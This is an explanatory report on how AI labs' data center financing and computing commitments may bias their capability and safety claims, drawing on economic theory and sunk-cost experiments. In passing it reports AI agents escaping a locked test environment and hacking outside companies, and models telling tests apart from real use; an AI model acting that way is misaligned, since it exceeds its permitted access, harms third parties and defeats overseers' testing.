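# How data center spending shapes what AI labs say about capability and safety

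## What AI labs have committed to spend and what they claim

An AI lab is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Training these models and running them for customers both require many specialised chips. The chips are housed in data centers, which are industrial buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. In 2026, the largest technology companies spent more on data centers than in any earlier year.

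Labs also tell the public what their models can do and how dangerous they are. Their audience includes the investors, lenders and customers whose money has to cover the computing bill. Critics suspect that this bill affects what labs say, because a lab that owes enormous sums for computers has a motive to talk up its models, rush their release and play down their risks. Testing that suspicion requires knowing how labs finance their computing and where they make their claims.

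### Who pays for a data center

Cloud providers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own data centers and rent out computing power, do most of the building. Analysts call the largest of them "hyperscalers" and usually include Oracle and Meta. Through 2024, these companies funded most of their investment with cash from their businesses. According to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, they then turned to borrowing and issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. By June 2026, the five had raised $255 billion that year from new shares and bonds, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

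Cloud providers also borrow indirectly. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual arrangement. A cloud provider and its partners create a separate legal entity, which buys or builds the data center with money from private lenders. The cloud provider keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the debt, and its rent repays the lenders. Meta, for example, owns 20% of two projects with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on the one in Texas in 2028 and the one in Louisiana in 2029 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In other deals, the landlord provides only a building with power, and the tenants bring their own computers. These tenants include smaller cloud companies that rent processing power to research labs, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*.

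Chip makers profit from this construction, and some now back the loans that fund it. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, through early 2032, any data center capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave fails to sell.

An independent lab is usually a data center's tenant or customer. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic runs its models on chips and in buildings that belong to cloud providers. It contracts for computing power years ahead and owes much of the money even if it uses little of that power. Sometimes lenders buy the chips for the lab. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up an entity to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent covers the debt payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the entity sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them,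 has promised to cover any shortfall. Anthropic owes the rent, but the debt never appears on its books. A lab can also take on an obligation before it signs a lease. The Information, a technology news outlet, describes agreements under which labs and cloud firms promise to reimburse a developer's early purchases if the lease falls through.

Unlike labs that rent data centers, Google and Meta build their own. A Google researcher therefore doesn't have to satisfy an outside data center owner, though Google's shareholders still expect a return.

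The same long-term contract can be future sales for the cloud provider, security for a lender and a debt-like promise for the lab. Whatever its legal form, the money must eventually come from people who pay for AI. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. Those expectations rest partly on what labs say about their models, which gives people reason to suspect that the spending influences what labs say.

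### Sunk, avoidable and take-or-pay costs

A sunk cost is money already spent, or owed whatever happens, that can't be recovered by any later decision. Someone who buys a non-refundable $80 concert ticket and then falls ill has lost the $80 whether they go or stay home. An avoidable cost is one that a person or firm can escape by not acting, such as the taxi fare to the concert before the passenger gets in.

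A take-or-pay commitment is a contract that requires the buyer to pay for capacity even if the capacity goes unused. Such contracts have long been common in the gas trade. For example, a factory might agree to buy 100 tons of gas a month at $50 a ton, and to pay $40 for every ton it doesn't take. It would pay $5,000 if it took all the gas and $4,000 if it took none, so its decision each month would affect only $1,000 of the bill.

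The factory has not yet paid next month's $4,000, and textbooks often call such sums "committed costs". The label makes no difference to the factory's decision. If it cannot cancel, it must pay the money whatever it decides. A lab that has promised to pay for computing power in 2029 is in the same position today, provided its contract has no way out.

Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) points out that companies could in theory renegotiate their commitments, and Chicago Booth warns lenders that a ten-year contract gives them little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days. A lab that can resell capacity it does not need also gets part of its money back. A lab's sunk cost is therefore no more than the headline figure for its commitments, and is probably some way below it. Even a large sunk cost proves nothing by itself, since in textbook economics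 it should not change what a firm does next.

### The size of the build-out

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The five largest cloud providers spent about $380 billion on it in 2025 by Chicago Booth's figure, and some other counts run higher. For 2026, four of them (without Oracle) plan $720–740 billion. All four now expect to spend more than Fitzgerald listed for them in January:

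| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Their free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion for the preceding twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The companies are still very profitable, and Chicago Booth finds none of the big cloud providers in financial difficulty.

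Commitments for later years are much larger. In October 2026, Bloomberg put the future commitments of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Leases that have not begun make up $1.3 trillion, and orders for equipment, energy and the like make up the other $1.9 trillion. Alphabet has the most, with over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Meta has more than $800 billion. In August, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had counted roughly $3 trillion across seven companies, including the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom.

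Bloomberg's $3 trillion total combines orders due soon with leases that run for up to 30 years, so it cannot be compared with one year's spending. Each company reports its commitments differently, and some of the money is not for data centers. The total includes content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, and Amazon's leases also cover warehouses and aircraft. Part of the growth since Bloomberg's July count of $2.4 trillion comes from adding Oracle, which had $260 billion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Murugaboopathy, a Reuters reporter.

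Under accounting rules, companies generally leave a signed lease off the balance sheet until the building is ready for use. Until then, they disclose the payments in the notes to their accounts. Murugaboopathy found that in August the five companies' signed leases not yet on their balance sheets came to nearly four times the lease debts already recorded there. If demand for AI falls short, the companies would have trouble getting rid of the capacity.

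Bloomberg's $3 trillion figure covers what cloud providers owe and excludes independent labs. Anthropic alone reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Adding the two figures would count some computers twice, once when the cloud provider buys them and again when the lab rents them.

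### Where labs make their claims

A capability claim is a lab's statement about what its models can do now or will do by some date. A safety claim is a lab's statement about how dangerous its models are or how well the lab controls that danger. Labs make both kinds of claims in several types of documents, which have different readers.

A lab's most widely read statement is the launch post, the web page that announces a new model. It usually includes test scores and examples of good work, and it is aimed at customers, software developers and journalists. Investor presentations are for people deciding whether to invest. Private labs normally keep them confidential, so outsiders learn of them mostly through leaks. Listed companies make similar statements publicly every quarter. In October 2026, for instance, Meta told investors that it expected to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse AI more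 than tenfold within a year, a forecast that anyone can check in late 2027.

A company files a prospectus, or S-1, with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus sets out the company's business, finances and risks, and a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The regulator does not vouch for the contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

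Labs make safety claims mainly in their more technical documents. A system card is published with a model and reports tests of its abilities and risks. A risk report periodically assesses the dangers from all the lab's models, including unreleased ones. Safety researchers, government institutes and specialist journalists read these documents closely, but most customers probably never open them. Together, the two documents are the main evidence on a lab's safety transparency, meaning how fully, accurately and promptly it publishes what it knows about its models' risks.

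A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these rules are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some of these practices.

A framework works mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or reporting. For example, a lab might decide to add protections to any model that could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. It then tests each model against that standard before release. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models had this ability, and they released them with additional safeguards. When a model crosses a threshold, the lab has to spend time and money, and the lab usually does the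 testing and makes the judgement itself. If financial pressure does distort safety claims, these judgements are a likely place for it to happen.

### Three suspicions, and what else could explain them

The general suspicion contains three separate ones, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

An investigator can check whether labs overstate what their models can do by comparing their claims with independent tests, or with what happened by the date a lab named. Companies without data centers exaggerate too, so to attribute exaggeration to data center spending, the investigator would also have to show that a lab's claims grow bolder as its financial obligations grow or as it nears a fundraising round.

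A second possibility is that labs release models sooner than they otherwise would. Evidence for this would include a lab spending less time on pre-launch testing after signing large contracts, or loosening its safety framework shortly before a release that the old rules would have delayed.

Labs may also understate risk. The natural test is to compare a lab's system cards and risk reports with the findings of outsiders who examined the same models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published two days after the company filed its prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic wants to sound as much as possible like a normal business and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is one reader's judgement of one document, and it doesn't establish whether debts, lawyers or habit produced the tone.

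Overstating capability can also conflict with understating risk, because some capabilities are dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. The warning also advertised how capable the model was, and a lab eager to impress investors might exaggerate such a danger.

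Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation for any evidence on these questions. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development, writing that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That pressure would exist even if every lab owned its computers outright. National policy gives labs another reason to hurry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that labs and US policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

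Sincere belief is harder to separate from the spending, because the belief may come first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. A lab that expects rapid progress will sign bigger contracts and make bolder predictions, so the two would rise together even if the contracts did not influence the predictions. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a lab may also miss a danger it was looking for in good faith.

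In 2026 labs did some things that a lab trying to hide risk would be unlikely to do. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training. But a lab gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down together than by slowing down alone.

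Researchers could compare a lab's statements before and after it signs a large contract, or compare the statements of two labs with the same rivals but different debts. This would only partly separate the effect of spending from the effect of competition, because competition is one reason labs sign the contracts. Amodei has said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it.

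## What economic theory predicts about labs' claims

Under the textbook rule, a firm ignores its sunk costs, but people often keep going because they have already spent so much. Computing contracts can affect a lab's behavior even if it avoids this mistake, because a contract that turns an avoidable cost into an unavoidable one changes what the lab stands to lose by waiting.

### The cost of waiting a month

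Suppose a lab has finished a new AI model that each month would bring in $2 billion and use $1 billion of computing. The lab's safety team asks for another month of tests. If the lab pays only for the computing it uses, the delay loses $2 billion of revenue but saves $1 billion on computing, for a net cost of $1 billion. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the lab owes the $1 billion whether or not it uses the computing, so the delay costs the full $2 billion.

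Suppose each lab expects the extra tests to prevent $1.5 billion of lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. The lab that pays as it goes would wait, and the lab with the take-or-pay commitment would launch. Both would be following the textbook rule, and their managers may care equally about safety.

This result depends on the chips sitting idle during the delay. The lab could instead use them to train its next model or run the safety tests. If that work is worth $1 billion a month to the lab, waiting again costs $1 billion and the contract makes no difference. In general, the cost of waiting is the lost revenue, minus any computing cost the lab avoids, minus the value of whatever else it does with the chips.

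The objection is serious for today's labs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab as one stock of computing power that customers, capability research and safety research compete for. He points out that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes its computing the same way, as "a single, fungible pool", and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. A lab like this has plenty of uses for a month of spare chips, so the take-or-pay effect on its release decisions is probably small for now.

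The pressure to release products could grow if demand disappointed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Gan notes, that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A month of training might also bring in no cash before the bill is due, even if it were eventually worth $1 billion. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reports. A lab short of cash would put less value on research and more on products it could sell immediately. The pressure to release should therefore be strongest after a slump in demand, when capacity is idle, and weakest in a boom.

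Labs also don't automatically use spare chips for safety work. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, though Gan cautions that the figure is based on rough labels for a single week. Some safety work needs calendar time and expert staff more than chips.

### Debt and limited liability

The owners of a limited company can lose no more than they invested. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analyzed the conflicts of interest that arise when such a company borrows. Economists call one of these conflicts risk-shifting. Suppose, for example, that a lab owes lenders $10 billion and can launch its next model carefully or hastily. A hasty launch is equally likely to succeed or fail.

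| | Careful launch | Hasty launch succeeds | Hasty launch fails | Hasty launch, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the lab | $11 billion | $16 billion | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Lenders receive | $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Owners keep | $1 billion | $6 billion | $0 | $3 billion |

The hasty launch destroys $2 billion of value on average, yet it triples the owners' expected payoff because they keep the gains if it succeeds, while the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. A take-or-pay commitment has the same effect as debt, since the landlord goes unpaid if the lab collapses.

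The incentive to launch hastily disappears when the debt is small. If the lab owed only $1 billion, the careful launch would leave its owners $10 billion and the hasty one $8 billion on average. Risk-shifting therefore applies to firms that might not be able to pay their debts. It has little relevance to Google or Meta while they remain very profitable, and more to an independent lab whose revenue falls behind its commitments.

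Lenders can also anticipate the problem and charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, so the owners bear the consequences of their own temptation in advance. Accident victims can't set such terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which lack the assets to cover the damage they might cause. A lab worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the other nine tenths doesn't enter its calculations. Debt makes this worse by using up assets that victims could claim, but a lab without debt would still have the problem. An expected government bailout would add to it.

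Both arguments assume that a company's managers want to maximize its owners' wealth. But executives who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may prefer to take fewer risks. Some labs also have an unusual legal form. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the company's board. These arrangements allow directors to choose the careful launch, though nothing in the theory shows that they would do so when money was short.

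### Capacity as a threat to rivals

Computing contracts can also change what rivals do. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979; journal version 1980) studies an established firm that chooses its capacity before a newcomer decides whether to enter the market. For example, an established firm that sells a coding assistant and rents computing by the hour will cut back in a price war once the price falls below its computing cost. If it has already paid for the computing and can't get the money back, it will keep selling, because any revenue is better than leaving the chips idle. A newcomer that foresees this may stay away.

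Economists have argued over how much capacity a firm should hold to deter entrants. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Michael Spence showed in 1977 that firms would keep idle capacity for this purpose, and Dixit traced the result to a threat that the firm would not carry out once a newcomer had arrived. Robles's *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (2000) shows that idle capacity can still be useful against entrants when demand is growing, as it is in AI. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* shows that more capacity isn't always better. When the established firm has fixed costs that it could avoid by leaving the market, a newcomer can build on a huge scale and push it out, so the established firm must usually build less at the start.

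On this theory, a lab has good reason to publicize its contracts, since they can deter competitors only if competitors know about them. The theory also predicts that the lab will price aggressively and release quickly. It doesn't predict what the lab will say about danger. If the theory is right, competition may explain both a lab's large contracts and its hurried releases.

### Living up to a share price

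Most labs fund themselves partly by selling shares, so they care what investors think. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in a 1989 model that this concern can lead managers to inflate this year's earnings at the expense of later years, even when investors know they are doing it.

The same logic applies to test scores. Suppose any lab can add ten points to its score by practicing on similar questions, without improving its product. Investors know this and subtract ten points from every score. A lab that refuses to inflate its score looks ten points worse than it is, so every lab inflates. The labs' effort is wasted because investors aren't fooled. Exaggerated scores therefore don't by themselves show that anyone was deceived.

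Managers can also change what they work on. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) describes how they put too much effort into whatever moves the figures that investors can see. Outsiders can see a high score on a coding test but not an accident that careful work prevented, so labs are likely to put too little effort into safety.

In 2005 Michael Jensen, who co-wrote the 1976 paper on debt, described a more dangerous situation, in which a share price rises so high that the company could justify it only by luck. Its managers can admit this and watch the price fall, or they can try to look as if they are on track, through flattering accounts, acquisitions or risky projects. Heavy computing commitments make admitting it riskier, because a lab that was counting on selling shares to pay for its computing may be unable to pay if its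 share price falls by half.

Jensen's argument applies only if the shares are overvalued, and nobody can be sure of that at the time. A lab advancing as fast as investors hope has no need to exaggerate its progress.

### Why silence should give a firm away

A lab can mislead people without saying anything false, by publishing its good results and withholding the bad ones. Economists who study disclosure usually assume that a firm may stay silent but that whatever it publishes is true, because auditors or courts would punish a lie. This assumption fits a system card's test results better than a chief executive's forecast.

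In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under this assumption, withholding bad results should not work. Smith explains why in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, imagining students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more show their grades, employers will assume that the others average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by showing theirs. The average of those still silent drops to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 shows their grades too, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unraveling. If it happened among labs, outsiders would learn every test result, however badly a lab needed money.

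Labs do withhold results, so one of the assumptions must fail. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. One of his answers is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has any information to reveal, so a firm that withholds bad news can be mistaken for one that has no news.

Suppose the safety of labs' models is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Half the labs have test evidence, and the other half have none and can't prove it. A lab with evidence publishes it if its model scores at least some cutoff, T. The silent labs then come in two groups:

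- Labs without evidence make up 1/2 of all labs, and their average safety is 1/2.
- Labs that have evidence and hide it make up T/2 of all labs, and their average safety is also T/2, because they range evenly from 0 to T.

Outsiders can't tell the groups apart, so they give every silent lab the combined average:

(1/2 × 1/2 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) ÷ (2 + 2T)

A lab exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by publishing, which earns it a rating of T, and by staying silent. Setting the average equal to T gives

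T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

A lab that has measured its model at 0.1 can therefore stay silent and get a rating of 0.41. Labs with no evidence lose out, because their models average 0.5 but get the same rating. About 29% of the silent labs are withholding a measurement.

The cutoff falls as outsiders become surer that labs have run the tests. The same calculation gives 0.24 if 90% of labs have evidence and 0.09 if 99% do. A rule that made labs reveal which tests they had run, but not the results, would therefore lead them to disclose many of the results too.

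Dye's theory predicts selective silence, but it doesn't link that silence to data center spending, because its equation for the cutoff doesn't include the amount of money at stake. A lab that needs $1 billion from investors has the same cutoff as one that needs $100 billion, as long as both want only a good rating.

Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that firms withhold information because disclosing it has a cost, for instance because it helps rivals. Labs give this reason for redactions in their safety reports. Suppose every lab has evidence and publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale. A lab at the cutoff, T, must earn the same by publishing, T − 0.1, as by staying silent, T/2, so T is 0.2. If the money that depends on a good rating doubles, the cost of disclosure is half as large relative to that money, and the cutoff falls to 0.1. In this theory, a lab that needs more from investors reveals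 more, which is the opposite of what critics suspect.

Assuming a fixed cost of disclosure is a simplification, because the harm depends on the news disclosed. As Smith explains, a company gladly announces its own breakthrough, which may discourage competitors. It has reason to hide news that would encourage them, such as evidence of high demand for a product they all sell. Some results are also hard to separate from trade secrets. For example, a detailed account of a dangerous ability might reveal how the lab trained the model. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses this kind of mixture to explain why managers release only part of what they know.

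These theories also predict less candor than managers show. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that such models could not explain how often managers volunteer bad news about earnings. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or fear that shareholders will sue if the news comes out late. Either motive could explain why OpenAI volunteered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

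### One fact, two audiences

A strong capability result can be both good and bad, though the calculations above treat each result as one or the other. Investors see a product that will sell, but the same result may put the model over a capability threshold and delay its release while the lab adds safeguards.

Suppose the lab with the new model has a framework that sets a threshold at 70 points on some test. The model scores 65 with ordinary instructions and 80 after engineers spend a week trying to get its best performance. If investors believe the model can score 80, the lab will raise $3 billion more in its next share sale. If the lab concedes that the model can score above 70, it must delay the launch by two months. The delay costs $2 billion if the lab pays only for the computing it uses, and $4 billion if it has a take-or-pay commitment and no other use for the chips.

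Suppose the lab has to give everyone the same score. If it pays as it goes, it would report 80, since the $3 billion gain exceeds the $2 billion cost of delay. Under the take-or-pay contract, delay would cost $4 billion, so it would report 65. If the lab can write separate documents for different readers, it does best by reporting 80 in the launch post and 65 in the system card. Both scores are true, and the lab gets the $3 billion without the cost of delay under either contract.

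The same financial pressure can thus lead a lab to overstate its models' abilities in one document and understate them in another. These distortions might cancel out in a test of whether the lab exaggerates overall, so it is better to compare what the lab says about the same ability in different places.

Economists have studied firms with a similar problem. In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Smith summarizes, good news pleases investors but makes some other party more likely to act against the firm. Wagenhofer found cases in which the firm reveals only middling results. Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, also in 1990, considered a firm that wants to impress investors without attracting a new competitor. The firm reveals everything if the competitor will probably enter anyway, but holds back if its disclosure would decide whether the competitor enters. By the same reasoning, a lab gains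 from playing down a dangerous ability only if its own judgement decides whether the threshold applies. If a government institute is going to measure the ability anyway, the lab might as well report it.

Several pressures could keep the two documents consistent. Investors and journalists can read both, and a contradiction would embarrass the lab. A lab that has already built the safeguards loses little if its model crosses the threshold. A frightening ability can also be good advertising, as Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos showed. The gap between the documents should be widest where safeguards would delay a release, where few people read both, and where only the lab runs the test.

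### Customers and insurers who pay for safety

Financial pressure could also make labs safer, because they need customers and customers dislike accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency loses money and reputation, so it will invest in safety itself or pay the provider for a safer model.

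Competition makes firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A firm that reduces its losses from accidents can also take business from its rivals, and it ignores the harm this does them. By Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), each firm's incentive to reduce such losses is about 2.3 times what it would be if the five acted together. But competition also lowers profits, which leaves firms less to invest.

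The provider, which corresponds to the lab, may invest too little in safety because its work makes every agency's product safer, but it bargains with each agency separately over fees and receives only part of the benefit. It invests more if customers pay a flat subscription than if they pay by the amount of text they process. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by use, according to Kahn. Many of them can reduce their use with little or no notice, which at least gives them a quick way to punish a lab whose model embarrasses them.

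Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. A travel agency will notice bad legal advice, but it has no way to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and little reason to pay for protection against that risk. Customers who want safety also give a lab a reason to appear safe, which may cost less than making its models safe.

Insurance might cover some of the remaining risk. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can inspect the lab, charge it more for bad practices or refuse to cover it. But insurance also weakens the lab's own motive to be careful, because the insurer pays. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance can still make labs more careful overall, especially about catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. Market forces already give labs some reason to avoid selling faulty products, but much less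 reason to prevent this kind of accident.

Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. Ordinary insurance policies typically exclude catastrophes. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged clients to hide information. He recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialized insurer that the labs own jointly. A lab would then have to give a full account of its risks to at least one outsider with money at stake, though the public might still see none of it.

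### Racing without bills to pay

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition, the main alternative explanation for hurried releases, as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

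Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n).

With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. A larger μ makes the race safer because talent then matters more relative to cutting corners.

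If the two teams know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead. A lab's capability claims are one way its rivals get this information, so in this model even true claims about a new AI system can endanger everyone.

Secrecy looks worse when competitors can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady pace. If AI gets ahead of safety, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. They race when this risk is low, slow down out of self-interest when it is high, and may do either in between. Hidden progress makes slowing down harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The two studies disagree about openness mainly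 because the teams in Armstrong and his colleagues' model choose their safety level once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival speed up and respond.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much rivalry speeds up AI development. Gan assumes that three competing labs pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He calculates that a common speed limit would stretch the period to 69 months. He then asks what could make labs go as fast as the scenario assumes. At that speed, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated risk by 8.3 points on his scale. If labs were only impatient and neglectful of the danger to others, they would refuse the delay only if it reduced risk by less than 0.75 points.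 In his model, the contest for commercial leadership has to account for the difference. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they responded to what their opponent had just done. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The experiment used a simplified game with no real company at stake.

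All of this can happen without a data center contract, so a rushed release is weak evidence that spending caused it. Contracts could still make a race worse. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms which care more about the future are more likely to slow down, and a lab that needs cash for next quarter's rent can't give much weight to later years. A lab with large fixed bills also suffers more when a rival takes its customers.

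The explanations differ in which labs they predict will hurry, and when. Rivalry should make a lab hurry when a competitor is close, regardless of what the lab owes, while take-or-pay contracts should make a lab hurry when it has paid for capacity it can't otherwise use, even with no competitor near.

| Theory | Role of computing bills | Capability claims | Release timing | Safety claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
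| Take-or-pay and the cost of delay | Large if chips would sit idle, small otherwise | No direct prediction | Earlier | Reluctance to find that a model has crossed a threshold |
| Risk-shifting | Large only if the lab may be unable to pay | No direct prediction | Earlier and riskier | No direct prediction |
| Capacity as a threat | Bills deter rivals | Publicity for computing contracts | Earlier | No prediction |
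| Overvalued shares | Bills make a fall in the share price more costly | Inflated, even if investors allow for it | Earlier, to meet expectations | Safety work gets less attention than visible results |
| Outsiders unsure what evidence exists | None | Good results published | No prediction | Bad results withheld |
| Disclosure that helps rivals | A greater need for investors leads to more disclosure | Withheld if they would encourage rivals | No prediction | Withheld if they reveal trade secrets |
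| Two audiences | Bills make crossing a threshold more costly | High in documents for investors | Earlier, if the lab avoids the threshold | Low estimates of dangerous abilities |
| Customers who pay for safety | Bills make customers more important | No direct prediction | Later, if a model has everyday faults | Prominent, but mostly about everyday errors |
| Insurance | None directly | No prediction | Later, if the insurer insists | Fuller to the insurer, perhaps not to the public |
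| Race between labs | None needed, though bills may add pressure | True claims can speed up rivals | Earlier when rivals are close | Fewer precautions, with no direct prediction about claims |

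## Experiments on people who have already spent money

The textbook rule about sunk costs describes what a sensible firm should do, and psychologists and economists have tested whether people follow it. They have also tested whether people with money at stake judge evidence differently, which is more relevant to what labs say.

### Theater tickets and an outclassed plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied what people paid for season tickets at the Ohio University Theater. Sixty buyers each asked for a $15 season ticket, and the seller charged them $15, $13 or $8 at random, explaining any discount as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Everyone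 had already paid and could attend at no further cost, so the difference suggests that people who had paid more felt more obliged to go.

This evidence is thin. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays, and the early difference was statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) points out that buyers may also have taken the full price as a sign of better plays.

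Arkes and Blumer got a much larger effect from an imaginary decision. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a similar plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. Other students read about the same rival, but their imagined company had spent nothing, and only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into such a plane. However, the first group's project was also nearly finished, so some of those students may just have wanted to complete it.

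New groups of students then rated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average rating was 41 among those who had already spent money and 34 among those who had not. This result is the most relevant to the suspicion about labs because it concerns what people believe about a product. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism made people keep spending or the decision to keep spending made them optimistic.

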